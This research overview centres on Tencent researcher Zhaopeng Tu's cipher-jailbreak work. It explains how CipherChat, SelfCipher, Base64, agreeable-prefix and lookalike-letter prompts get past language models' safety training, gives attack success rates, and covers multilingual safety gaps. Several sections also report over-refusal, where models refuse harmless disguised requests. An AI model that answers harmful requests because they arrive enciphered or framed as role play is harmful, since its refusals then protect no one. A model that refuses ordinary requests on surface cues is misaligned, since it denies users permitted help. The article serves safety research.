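# Zhaopeng Tu on ciphers and the limits of language-model safety training

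## Who Zhaopeng Tu is and what the cipher paper claims

Zhaopeng Tu (涂兆鹏) is a computer scientist at Tencent, the Chinese internet company behind WeChat. He works on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, and spent most of his career on machine translation. He is also the last of seven authors on *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, a paper on ciphers and AI safety. In it, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model, often answered harmful requests in cipher that it refused in plain English or Chinese. They explained that developers had trained the model to refuse in ordinary language and that this training had not carried over to ciphers. The finding raises a general question about how far safety training on some kinds of input extends to kinds the developers left out.

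### Career and authorship

The publication list on Tu's older home page starts in 2010 with a paper on statistical machine translation, and most of the papers from the following decade and more are also about translation. Some address narrow problems. Several are about pronouns that Chinese speakers drop but English grammar requires, and a well-known 2016 paper is about keeping track of which words in a sentence a system has already translated. When the list was current, Tu was a principal researcher at Tencent AI Lab.

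Tu turned to large language models in 2023. His page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Zhaopeng Tu*, lists a paper from that January in which he and four colleagues tested ChatGPT as a translator. Three of those colleagues later wrote the cipher paper with him. Later entries cover reasoning models (one paper is about how much effort they spend on sums like 2+3) and agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. Only a small share of his papers are about safety. By May 2026, Tu's home page listed him as leader of the Digital Human Algorithm Team in Tencent's Hunyuan Multimodal Department, which builds "companion agents", AI partners for long-term personal use. Hunyuan is Tencent's family of AI models.

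The author page *Zhaopeng Tu* in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research, lists a 2026 study by Zihao Yi, Tu and others on how well language models play fictional characters. The models got steadily worse as the characters became more wicked, and heavily safety-aligned models did particularly badly. Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training is the cause, though comparing models is not enough to confirm this, and they call for alignment that takes context into account. If they are right, safety training is interfering with harmless fiction, which is the opposite of the complaint about ciphers, that safety training does not reach far enough.

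Youliang Yuan of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, is the first author of the cipher paper. Yuan did the work as an intern at Tencent AI Lab, as did two of the co-authors, Wenxuan Wang and Jen-tse Huang. Pinjia He, also in Shenzhen, is the corresponding author. Tu is listed last, a position that in this field usually goes to a senior researcher who supervised the work, but the paper has no statement of who did what. The final version appeared at ICLR 2024, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Tu does not appear to have discussed the subject in his own name in any public talk, post or interview, in English or Chinese. His public views on safety come from co-authored papers, so it is safest to treat the claims in them as the group's.

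### Safety alignment, jailbreaks and ciphers

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model its knowledge and skills, including harmful ones, but no settled habit of refusing anything. Safety alignment is the further training that leads the model to decline harmful requests and avoid harmful content.

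Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample requests, including refusals where appropriate, and the developers train the model to imitate them. The developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. Developers also use red teaming, in which testers look for requests that get past the safety training, and then train the model against the ones they find. OpenAI spent six months on this kind of work before it released GPT-4.

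Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, describe two later additions to the list in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. One is an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system's instructions above the user's, and the user's above text from third parties. The other is deliberative alignment, in which the model reasons about whether a request is safe before it answers. Shida and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning removes no ability from the model and only makes refusal more likely. They take this idea from studies of how models learn to reason, so applying it to safety training is an analogy. But jailbreaks make the conclusion hard to avoid, since they can't elicit an answer that the model is unable to produce.

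A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to give an answer it was trained to refuse. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) describe an attacker who starts with a request *P* that the model would refuse, and sends a modified version, *P′*, hoping for an on-topic answer to *P*. The attacker can type into a chat window but cannot see or alter the model's inner workings. Wei and colleagues classified each outcome as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear, and did not grade the answers for accuracy. A successful jailbreak in this sense means that the refusal failed, but the answer would not necessarily have helped anyone do harm.

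A cipher is a rule for rewriting text as other symbols. Anyone who knows the rule can reverse it. A Caesar cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places down the alphabet. Yuan and colleagues used a shift of three, which turns "hello" into "khoor". They also count character encodings, the numbers computers use to store letters, as ciphers. In ASCII, for example, "hello" is 104 101 108 108 111. These encodings are not secret, but they suit this purpose because they preserve the text's meaning while making it look nothing like an ordinary sentence.

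### The thesis and its limits

Yuan and colleagues argue that developers do safety training mainly in natural language, for both requests and replies, while capable models can also read and write other kinds of text, including several ciphers. If so, there should be requests that a model understands but that its safety training didn't cover. The group built a test framework, CipherChat, to look for such requests and found many. They conclude that developers need to extend safety alignment to non-natural languages "to match the capability of the underlying LLMs".

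The first premise is an assumption, and Yuan and colleagues present it as one. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's safety data, so nobody outside the company could count how much of it, if any, was in cipher. The assumption is still reasonable, because people write and rate the examples, and few of them would do so in cipher. Yuan and colleagues could test the second premise directly by checking whether a model's replies in cipher made sense.

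The paper's argument implies that safety training generalizes beyond its examples, but not as far as the model's abilities do, so the model can understand some harmful requests that its safety training doesn't cover. The remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose depends on this generalization. They suggest applying the familiar methods (supervised fine-tuning, RLHF, red teaming) to enciphered text. No developer can write out every harmful request in every cipher, so the proposal makes sense only if training on some enciphered requests also protects against others. The argument therefore doesn't support the much stronger reading that the title invites, in which safety training never generalizes and a clever enough model will always escape it.

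Even the narrow thesis leaves open whether safety training on a handful of ciphers would protect a model against others. Such training might teach the model to judge any request by its meaning, whatever the symbols, which would make the remedy practical. Or each new cipher might need its own examples, and developers could never cover them all because people can always invent more. Yuan and colleagues did not test the remedy and left it to future research. A later NeurIPS paper, *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, gives some grounds for pessimism, because models that were better at decoding ciphers were also easier to jailbreak with them, and many of the ciphers were of a kind that developers could not have included in safety training beforehand.

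### Two explanations of jailbreaks

The cipher paper's theory comes from *Jailbroken*, which Wei and colleagues presented as a talk at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. They proposed that safety training fails in two ways.

They call the first competing objectives. Developers train a model to do several things at once: to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to stay safe. Usually these aims agree. An attacker can write a request so that they collide, and safety may then lose. Wei and colleagues trace the problem to what the training optimizes. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the quantity to maximize was roughly

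reward − β × (drift from the starting model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text)

where β and γ are weights that the developers choose. Safety enters only through the reward, and there it shares the space with helpfulness. The other two terms pull the model back towards what it was before. A trade-off between safety and everything else is therefore built into the formula, and a larger model trained on the same formula inherits it.

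Wei and colleagues tested the idea on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming. When they required GPT-4 to begin its reply in a tone of agreement, it gave a harmful answer to 22% of them. When they required a neutral greeting instead, it did so for 6%. Text that opens with agreement very rarely turns to refusal in the next sentence, and pretraining inclines the model towards the likely continuation.

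The second failure, mismatched generalization, happens when a model has abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. It picks these up because pretraining uses far more text, and far more varied text, than safety training does. Their main example is Base64, a code that computers use to send files as plain characters. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% of the 32 requests in plain English and to 34% when the exchange was in Base64. The older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed at 3% in Base64 because it mostly could not read the code, and 91% of its replies were unclear.

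GPT-4 still refused 66% of the requests in Base64, which suggests that safety training extends at least partly beyond natural language. The effect also shrank to 9%, three requests out of 32, when only the question was in code. Wei and colleagues infer that the words a model has already written affect whether it refuses. The agreeable opening exploits the same weakness, so even the standard example of mismatched generalization seems to involve some of the other failure. All these percentages are imprecise because there were only 32 requests.

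They think greater scale alone does not close the gap and may widen it, since safety training must cover each new ability. GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a Caesar cipher with a shift of thirteen, but they guessed that its successor might. They call instead for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they guard. A filter that cannot decode Base64 will not detect a harmful request written in it. Yuan and colleagues call for much the same thing for ciphers.

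Both explanations remain hypotheses. Wei and colleagues could not examine the internals of GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude and called their evidence indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the pair as a prominent hypothesis and considered the exact reasons for the failures poorly understood. It proposes sorting jailbreaks by the domains of language that each stage of training covers, which refines the coverage idea.

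Yuan and colleagues classify their result as mismatched generalization and say that it confirms and extends what Wei and colleagues found. The label fits the encoding well. But CipherChat also assigns the model a role and shows it sample conversations with unsafe answers. Both rely on the model's readiness to follow instructions, so competing objectives are also involved. In the SelfCipher condition, the model is told that the conversation is in cipher, but every word is in ordinary language, so unfamiliar symbols cannot explain any failure there.

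## What the cipher experiments found and what they prove

### The design

CipherChat gives a model instructions for conversing in a cipher, a few sample exchanges in which the assistant gives harmful answers, and then a harmful question in that cipher. The model replies in cipher, and a simple program decodes the reply. Yuan and colleagues ran this on the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used 199 questions in each of 11 safety domains, including crimes, privacy, insults and mental health, and asked them in both Chinese and English. The questions came from a benchmark for Chinese language models. The group dropped those tied to Chinese culture, translated the rest with Google Translate, and corrected the translations by hand.

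GPT-4 also judged the replies, including its own. People checked its verdicts only in the crimes domain, on samples of 50, and agreed with 96.3% of them on average. Agreement was lowest for GPT-3.5's replies in ASCII, at 79.2%. It never fell below 97.9% for GPT-4's replies, so the crimes figures for GPT-4 are fairly reliable.

The other domains are harder to interpret. One question in the insult domain is a rude complaint about a computer program, and one in the physical-harm domain is about whether long phone use affects eyesight. Neither calls for a refusal. An unsafe reply to such questions is a callous or abusive one, and the model can imitate the unsafe replies in the sample exchanges. In some domains of this kind, close to 100% of GPT-4's replies were unsafe, but that is weak evidence that it had stopped refusing dangerous requests. The crimes domain is a better test, and the group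 ran its controls there.

### Telling safety from incomprehension

A model that can't read a cipher tends to reply with harmless gibberish, so counting only unsafe replies would make it look well protected. The group therefore separately measured the validity rate, the share of responses that are natural and relevant to the question, whether safe or not. Two annotators read 50 replies for each model and cipher. In the English tests, 100% of GPT-4's replies were valid in ASCII, 94% in the Caesar cipher and 86% in Morse code, but only 24% in Atbash, which reverses the alphabet. For GPT-3.5, 48% were valid in ASCII and 0% in the other three.

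Later work shows that a low rate of harmful answers can be misleading. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, gave 300 harmful requests to five small open models. The models gave 343 harmful answers out of 1,500 in plain English and only 2 in Base64, but 65.6% of the Base64 replies were comprehension failures. Mistral 7B, the least safe of the five in plain English, would reply that it had decoded a request and then give a recipe for tomato sauce. The automated judge was somewhat quicker than the human checker to call a reply a comprehension failure, so the true share may be lower, but most of the apparent safety still came from not understanding the requests.

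A model can also look safe because it refuses everything in an unusual format. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, tested for this with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. They disguised both sets by swapping some Latin letters for Cyrillic lookalikes. Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones in plain text, but 99% of each when they were disguised. Most of the change came from the sentence that told the model the text was encoded. Adding that sentence before ordinary English was enough to raise refusals of harmless requests to 83%. The sentence hardly affected Qwen2.5-7B.

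The cipher paper's appendix includes a small test with harmless requests, which Zhang and colleagues overlook when they list the paper among those without one. Yuan and colleagues put 100 everyday instructions through CipherChat, and GPT-4 carried out 98% of them successfully in ASCII and 84% in Caesar. GPT-4 was therefore reading the ciphers and following the instructions. The test doesn't show how well GPT-4 distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, because the everyday instructions were on different subjects from the harmful questions.

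### The main result

With ASCII, the most effective English encoding, GPT-3.5 gave unsafe replies 23.7% of the time and GPT-4 72.1%, averaged over the 11 domains. With Unicode, the most effective Chinese encoding, the rates were 17.4% and 45.2%. When the group asked the crimes questions without encoding them, neither model gave an unsafe answer in either language.

The group inferred from this that more powerful models give less safe replies in cipher. GPT-4 understands instructions better and follows them more closely, so it works out what the cipher means and gives a relevant answer. One result in the crimes domain went the other way, with GPT-3.5 unsafe 26.6% of the time in Chinese Unicode and GPT-4 only 10.7%.

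The validity rates weaken the inference further. The unsafety rate is the share of all responses judged unsafe, so garbled replies count as safe, and GPT-3.5 produced many more of them. Dividing each unsafety rate by the matching validity rate roughly estimates how often a model's intelligible replies were unsafe.

| Condition (crimes domain) | GPT-3.5, all replies | GPT-3.5, valid replies | GPT-4, all replies | GPT-4, valid replies |
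|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII, English | 37.2% | about 78% | 68.3% | about 68% |
| UTF, Chinese | 39.2% | about 75% | 46.2% | about 47% |
| Unicode, Chinese | 26.6% | about 37% | 10.7% | about 11% |
| SelfCipher, English | 38.2% | about 38% | 70.9% | about 74% |
| SelfCipher, Chinese | 35.7% | about 36% | 53.3% | about 53% |

The adjusted figures are estimates. They rest on validity rates from 50 replies each and on the assumption that every unsafe reply was valid. The two models are too close to rank in ASCII, especially since the judge was least reliable for GPT-3.5 there. But among valid replies, GPT-4 does not look clearly less safe than GPT-3.5 in any of the three real encodings. GPT-4 was better at using the encodings, which fits the idea of mismatched generalization but gives no reason to think that its safety training was weaker than GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 was clearly less safe only under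 SelfCipher, which doesn't encode anything.

### What the encoding did and what the context did

CipherChat combines three things that might each lead a model to answer a question it would otherwise refuse: the encoding, the instructions about talking in cipher, and the harmful examples. The group removed or replaced the instructions and the examples in turn. The table shows how many of the 199 crimes questions GPT-4 answered unsafely in English, calculated from the published percentages.

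| Set-up | Morse | Caesar | ASCII | SelfCipher (nothing encoded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set-up | 110 | 146 | 136 | 141 |
| Without the instructions | 121 | 105 | 115 | 2 |
| Harmless examples in place of harmful ones | 79 | 51 | 4 | 2 |
| No examples | hardly any valid replies | hardly any valid replies | 13 | 6 |

In ASCII, GPT-4 gave 136 unsafe answers (68.3%) when the prompt included harmful examples and 4 (2.0%) when the examples were harmless, although the questions, encoding and instructions stayed the same. The same change reduced the count in Caesar from 146 (73.4%) to 51 (25.6%). The drop was smallest in Morse, from 110 to 79.

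Harmful examples alone, in plain English with no mention of ciphers, led to only 2 unsafe answers (1.0%). The number rose to between 105 and 121 when the group enciphered the conversation but left out the instructions, and to 141 when they kept the instructions but enciphered nothing. So once the harmful examples were in place, either using a cipher or just mentioning one was enough to prevent most refusals, and doing both added little.

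The tests with harmless examples provide the best evidence that encoding itself has an effect. In those tests, GPT-4 gave 2 unsafe answers when the prompt only mentioned a cipher, 51 when it used real Caesar and 79 when it used real Morse. The comparison is imperfect because the instructions for a real cipher also explain how it works. Still, GPT-4 had no harmful examples to copy, and it answered dozens of questions that it would have refused in plain English. Wei and colleagues' Base64 result also suggests that encoding has its own effect.

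In ASCII, the effect almost vanished without harmful examples. If safety training simply failed to reach encoded text, ASCII should have been among the least safe encodings, because GPT-4 read it better than any other English encoding. Harmless examples may protect somewhat, since GPT-4 gave 13 unsafe answers in ASCII with no examples and 4 with harmless ones, but 13 is still far below the 136 it gave with harmful examples. Yuan and colleagues don't explain why the ciphers differ so much. On their figures, the encoding accounts for a large part of the failure in Morse, a smaller part in Caesar and very little in ASCII.

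### SelfCipher

SelfCipher encodes nothing, yet it matched or beat the real ciphers in most comparisons. With it, 70.9% of GPT-4's answers were unsafe in English and 53.3% in Chinese.

The group explains this by suggesting that language models have a "secret cipher" of their own. Earlier research had suggested that smaller models such as RoBERTa attach meanings to strings that look like nonsense to people. Yuan and colleagues proposed that GPT-4 had learned about human ciphers in pretraining, developed something similar, and used it when the instructions mentioned a cipher. They tested this by replacing the mention of a cipher with the name of an ordinary language. Unsafe answers fell from 70.9% to 1.0% in English and from 53.3% to 9.6% in Chinese. They also found that GPT-4 sometimes exchanged strings of random-looking characters with the user under these instructions.

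Both findings can be explained without a hidden code. The strings would be evidence of one only if they had a recoverable meaning, which the group didn't show. The change of wording shows that mentioning a cipher matters, but that could be because it gives GPT-4 an unusual scenario to role-play, which telling it to speak English doesn't. In a spot check on one question, an invented word worked as well as "cipher", and GPT-4 can't have learned a cipher by a name that somebody had just made up.

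Two further results count against the hypothesis. First, the group invented ciphers with random alphabets, which could not have appeared in pretraining, and the models failed to use them even after more than ten examples. A model is therefore less likely to build a working cipher from a few lines of plain text. Second, Falcon-Chat, an open model with 180 billion parameters, gave no valid replies in Caesar or ASCII, yet 70% of its SelfCipher replies were unsafe. Falcon may have had weak safety training to begin with, but skill with ciphers doesn't explain its unsafe replies.

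Role play is a simpler explanation. The instructions give the model a role and the examples show how someone in that role answers, which would make SelfCipher a case of competing objectives. This also fits the controls, in which unsafe answers nearly disappeared when either the role or the harmful examples were missing. The group later moved towards this view. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024), a paper by Yuan, Tu and others on a new way to train refusals, describes SelfCipher as combining role-playing with examples to deceive the model into believing the conversation is in cipher.

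Yuan and colleagues also suggested an intermediate explanation, that merely telling a model it is not speaking a natural language may be enough to bypass its safety training. If so, SelfCipher would still be a failure of generalization, but across situations rather than symbols. The experiments can't rule this out. Either way, SelfCipher's 70.9% is not evidence that encoded text escapes safety training.

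### Are more capable models less safe?

The cipher paper includes a counterexample in Claude 2, Anthropic's leading model in 2023. It gave valid replies in ASCII 96% of the time, nearly as often as GPT-4, and none of them was unsafe. Under SelfCipher, 6% of its replies were unsafe. The sample was small, and a true rate of a few percent could easily produce no unsafe replies in 50, but chance can't explain the difference from GPT-4, whose rate in ASCII was 68.3%. Evidently a model could read an encoding well and still refuse harmful requests, even when the prompt contained harmful examples. Yuan and colleagues had no access to Anthropic's training data, so they could not tell whether Claude 2 had been trained on encoded requests or had generalized from ordinary ones.

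In the group's 2023 tests, the stronger of two OpenAI models was worse at resisting SelfCipher, but the 2024 tests reversed that order. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, SelfCipher succeeded 6.5% of the time on the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo and 81.0% of the time on a newer version of GPT-3.5. The percentages from the two sets of tests can't be compared directly, because the later one used 200 questions from two other datasets, five harmful examples instead of three, and human judges who counted an answer as harmful only if it gave specific, usable information. The order can still be compared, because both models faced the same questions and rules within each test.

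OpenAI may have improved GPT-4's safety training in general, or trained the model specifically against SelfCipher, since the method was already public. The same paper gives some reason to suspect the narrower fix, because GPT-4 Turbo still gave harmful answers to 82.5% of requests disguised as unfinished computer code. Either way, greater intelligence did not make the vulnerability to SelfCipher unavoidable.

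In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked five models only to decode harmless and harmful enciphered texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best decoder and also held back most on harmful texts. It got 99% of the harmless Caesar texts exactly right but only 64% of the harmful instructions. GPT-4o went from 90% to 76% in Caesar and showed no drop in Morse. Maskey and colleagues count holding back as a fault, because decoding a harmful sentence isn't the same as acting on it. The result is more encouraging as evidence about generalization, since Claude seems to have recognized the harmful meaning through the cipher. Some of the drop could instead come from differences in length and style between the harmless and harmful texts.

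### Encoded requests to newer models

Simple encoding now rarely works against the strongest models that researchers have tested this way. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) put 7,826 harmful requests to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, each in six fixed disguises, for 46,956 attempts per model. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed, and 80 answers from Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 from Fable 5 (0.04%) met that standard. These totals combine the results for Base64 and ciphers with those for four other disguises, including role play and harmful examples. The study also didn't repeat CipherChat, which worked in 2023 largely because it combined several of these disguises in one prompt.

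Fixed disguises are also the easiest kind of attack to prepare for. When Franco let another model rewrite each request in response to refusals, the success rate rose to 8.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5. On the two kinds of attack that all three models faced, the newer Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5, giving harmful answers 8.2% of the time compared with 2.7%, though the attacking model had changed between the two rounds. Robustness doesn't seem to rise or fall steadily with capability.

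In the 2026 study *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, two open Qwen models of moderate size (14 and 32 billion parameters) could decode Base64, and about a fifth of their replies to harmful requests written in Base64 passed a low threshold for harmfulness. Llama-3.1-8B could not decode Base64, and none of the models tested could decode ROT13. Together with Maddula's results, this suggests that the danger is greatest for models of intermediate ability, which can read a code but whose safety training doesn't yet cover it. The studies used different questions and judges, so this pattern is a guess.

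Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring how far safety training carries over. They followed one open model, Tülu 3, through three successive stages of post-training and compared how often it refused harmful and harmless requests at each stage. The difference grew from 55 to 80 percentage points in plain text, and from 20 to 46 with the Cyrillic lookalike letters. The improvement on disguised text came mostly from refusing fewer harmless requests. Because it was almost the same size as the improvement on plain text, the gap between the two barely changed, going from about 35 points to 34.

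## Safety gaps between human languages and in images

Human languages are a more practical test than ciphers of whether safety training reaches as far as a model's abilities, because people who write to a chatbot in Bengali are rarely trying to evade its safeguards. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) compared how safely four chatbots answered the same questions in ten languages. Five of its seven authors also wrote the cipher paper, and the reasoning is similar. If developers do most of their safety training in English, models should be less safe in other languages.

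### The XSafety benchmark

The group's benchmark, XSafety, has 2,800 items per language, 200 for each of 14 safety issues. Thirteen of the issues come from the Chinese benchmark that also supplied CipherChat's questions. Of those, seven are everyday subjects such as crime, insults and mental health, and six are manipulative instructions, such as telling the model to ignore a question and repeat a harmful claim. The last issue, commonsense physical safety, comes from an English dataset. As with CipherChat, the group dropped items tied to Chinese culture and translated the rest with Google Translate, but this time professional translators proofread the results in two rounds.

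The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies from each model. The models all date from 2023. It also shows each language's share of the pretraining text for GPT-3, since OpenAI had not published those figures for ChatGPT.

| Language | Share of GPT-3's text | ChatGPT | PaLM-2 | LLaMA-2-Chat | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.65% | 1.0 | 10.3 | 14.6 | 6.0 |
| French | 1.82% | 13.7 | 15.4 | 16.8 | 9.4 |
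| German | 1.47% | 14.7 | 16.4 | 18.0 | 11.7 |
| Spanish | 0.77% | 8.5 | 14.3 | 20.7 | 11.2 |
| Russian | 0.19% | 12.5 | 14.1 | 17.7 | 16.7 |
| Japanese | 0.11% | 21.0 | 29.9 | 29.0 | 39.8 |
| Chinese | 0.10% | 8.1 | 21.6 | 26.5 | 10.6 |
| Arabic | 0.03% | 9.2 | 17.4 | not supported | 56.6 |
| Hindi | 0.01% | 18.3 | 17.0 | 36.5 | 63.2 |
| Bengali | under 0.005% | 37.4 | 21.9 | not supported | 81.6 |
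| Average without English | | 15.9 | 18.7 | 23.6 | 33.4 |

Every model was safest in English. The group noted that the least safe languages were generally the ones with the least training text. This is true at the extremes, since Bengali has the smallest share and ChatGPT and Vicuna were both least safe in it. The correlation is weaker in between. ChatGPT was safer in Chinese and Arabic than in French and German, although GPT-3's training text contained more than ten times as much German as Chinese. PaLM-2, which Google trained on a more even mix of languages, was less safe in Japanese than in Bengali. These language shares also describe pretraining text, while the argument is about safety training.

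### Checking the judge

Google Translate put the replies into English, and ChatGPT then judged them. Two people reviewed 4,000 replies by ChatGPT and LLaMA-2 in eight languages, and agreed with the automatic judge on 89.3% of ChatGPT's replies and 88.2% of LLaMA-2's. The judge's error rate of about 11% is similar to many of the unsafety rates themselves, so differences of a few points between languages mean little.

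The human reviewers confirmed that both models were safest in English, but they ranked the other languages differently from the automatic judge. Spanish went from ChatGPT's second-safest language after English to its second least safe. The reviewers also found a somewhat smaller gap between English and the other seven languages. They judged 2.3% of ChatGPT's English replies unsafe and an average of 8.5% in the other languages, compared with the automatic judge's 2.0% and 10.4%.

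The review left out Bengali and Arabic, so the 37.4% for Bengali comes only from the automatic judge. The group chose the reviewers for their English, so the reviewers presumably read the translations too and could not have caught errors that Google Translate introduced.

Other automatic judges did worse. Claude 3 called 85.1% of ChatGPT's replies unsafe and Gemini 44.8%, when the human figure was 7.7%.

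### Weak comprehension or missing safety training

A model might answer unsafely in Bengali because its safety training doesn't cover the language or because it doesn't understand Bengali well. XSafety can mix up these two causes, as in its commonsense items. In one, the model must pick the unsafe way to keep warm, either using antifreeze or wrapping up in a blanket. A model that picks the blanket is marked "unsafe", even though it has only misunderstood the question or lacked a piece of knowledge. ChatGPT's multilingual results were worst on the commonsense items.

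The commonsense items can explain only part of the gap. They make up one issue in 14, so random guessing would add about 3.6 percentage points to a model's average, and getting every item wrong would add about 7. The human reviewers' sample didn't include these items and still showed a gap. The Chinese results are also evidence that poor comprehension doesn't explain the whole gap. Apart from the commonsense items, the Chinese questions are the originals, so translation can't have garbled them. ChatGPT handled Chinese well but was still less safe in Chinese than in English.

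The two causes are still hard to tell apart. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) argues that testing free-form replies in poorly supported languages often confuses safety with basic grammatical failure, so it uses a choice between fixed answers instead.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, looked for the cause inside three open models. They compared ten high-resource languages, which have plenty of text online, with six low-resource ones such as Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the high-resource languages but 43.9% in the low-resource ones. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so their refusals there were not random.

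Aziz and colleagues then recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. They averaged these separately over harmful and harmless requests in the ten high-resource languages. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and a new request's position along it serves as a harmfulness score. In most languages, a harmful request outscored a harmless one more than 85% of the time, even in several cases where the model seldom refused. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. When the researchers pushed the activations further in the harmful direction, many of the refusals came back. In these cases the model had represented the harm internally but hadn't refused, which fits mismatched generalization much better than incomprehension.

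Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a bleaker conclusion about Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They calculated the same kind of difference, *r*, separately for English and for each African language, and measured how much of the English one reappeared:

retained share = (*r*<sub>English</sub> · *r*<sub>other</sub>) / (*r*<sub>English</sub> · *r*<sub>English</sub>)

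The share was below 10% for most combinations of model and language, and sometimes negative. Swahili in a Llama model was the exception, at 27%. Oppong and colleagues take this as evidence against a universal representation of harm that covers these languages.

The two results are partly compatible, because a faint signal can still rank requests correctly. A negative signal can't, so some disagreement remains, which may come from differences in method. Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages and chose the layer of each model where the direction most influenced refusals, while Oppong and colleagues used only English and reported their main figures for layer 16 in every model. Oppong and colleagues also measured only activations, so Aziz and colleagues have better evidence about why models fail to refuse.

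### Thinking in English first

If English safety training partly carries over to other languages, a model might answer foreign-language questions more safely by working through them in English. Wang, Tu and colleagues tested this by instructing ChatGPT to think in English and then answer in the original language. In the version they published in 2024, unsafe answers in Chinese, Russian, Japanese and Hindi fell from 16.8% to 9.7%. The instruction doesn't mention safety, so the improvement suggests that ChatGPT was drawing on safe behavior it had learned in English. Its replies also support this explanation, since they tended to open with an apology, as its English refusals did.

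The remedy is less effective than the headline figure implies. The group tested it on only three of the 14 issues. In an earlier version of the paper, which used six, the rate fell from 19.1% to 14.6%, and a plain request to answer safely lowered it further, to 11.8%. Thinking in English helped less in Japanese and Hindi than in Russian, which the group attributed to the difficulty of translating between English and the first two languages. The other three models hardly improved under any of the instructions.

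The earlier version also included the reverse instruction, to think in the original language and reply in English, which lowered the rate to 11.7%. The language of the reply therefore seems to matter as well as the language of the question, much as Wei and colleagues found with Base64.

Wang, Tu and colleagues say that safety training in English generalizes to other languages to some extent, but that developers still need to train in those languages directly. In their comparison, ChatGPT's rate of unsafe responses was 9.3 points lower than PaLM-2's in English but only 2.8 points lower on average in other languages. They suggest that OpenAI had put more work into safety, mostly in English, and that much of the benefit did not carry over to other languages.

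### Training in three languages and testing in ten

Nobody outside OpenAI knew which languages ChatGPT's safety training had covered. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by doing additional safety training themselves, in English, Chinese and Korean only, and testing the models in ten languages. They compared their method, Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment (LASA), with several standard ones, including KTO, which trains a model on replies marked as good or bad. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over two sets of harmful requests.

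| Model and training | English (trained) | Korean (trained) | Thai (untrained) | Bengali (untrained) | Swahili (untrained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 12% | 42.5% | 22% | 52% | 52% |
| with KTO | 0.5% | 2% | 1.5% | 12% | 22% |
| with LASA | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 6.5% | 12% | 10% | 39.5% | 71% |
| with KTO | 0% | 4% | 3% | 19.5% | 65% |
| with LASA | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 10.5% | 19% |

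Ordinary training almost eliminated harmful answers in Thai, a language it didn't include, but barely improved Qwen in Swahili. This is some of the clearest evidence that training transfers only partly between languages.

Yang and colleagues' explanation is essentially mismatched generalization. They found that early and late layers of a model group sentences mainly by language, while a layer near the middle, which they call the semantic bottleneck, groups them mainly by meaning. To locate it, they scored how tightly each layer's activations clustered by meaning and by language, and chose the layer where the meaning score exceeded the language score by the most. LASA trains a small classifier on that layer to recognize harmful requests, and then trains the model to use the classifier's output when it replies.

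LASA cut Llama's average attack success rate from 24.7% to 2.8%, but KTO alone cut it to 4.4%. LASA therefore contributes most in languages like Swahili, where ordinary training transfers poorly.

LASA is still limited by how well the model understands the input. Across Qwen models of different sizes, the classifier got better at recognizing harm in Swahili as the models' general ability in Swahili improved, and then levelled off. LASA also worked less well when a request only implied its harmful meaning. With emoji that conveyed their meaning indirectly, it lowered the attack success rate from 33% to 11%, while one of the standard methods lowered it to 4%. Emoji are the closest thing in the study to a cipher, so LASA may not help much with encodings that a model has to work out step by step.

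In *Soteria*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) edited models directly. They identified the attention heads (components that pass information between words) that matter most in each language. They then trained a harmful copy of the model, calculated how its parameters differed from the original's, and subtracted that difference from the chosen heads, which hold about 3% of the parameters. In Llama 3.1, a version that edited only the heads shared by most of the languages cut the attack success rate from 52% to 22% in Tamil, but only from 34% to 32% in Bengali.

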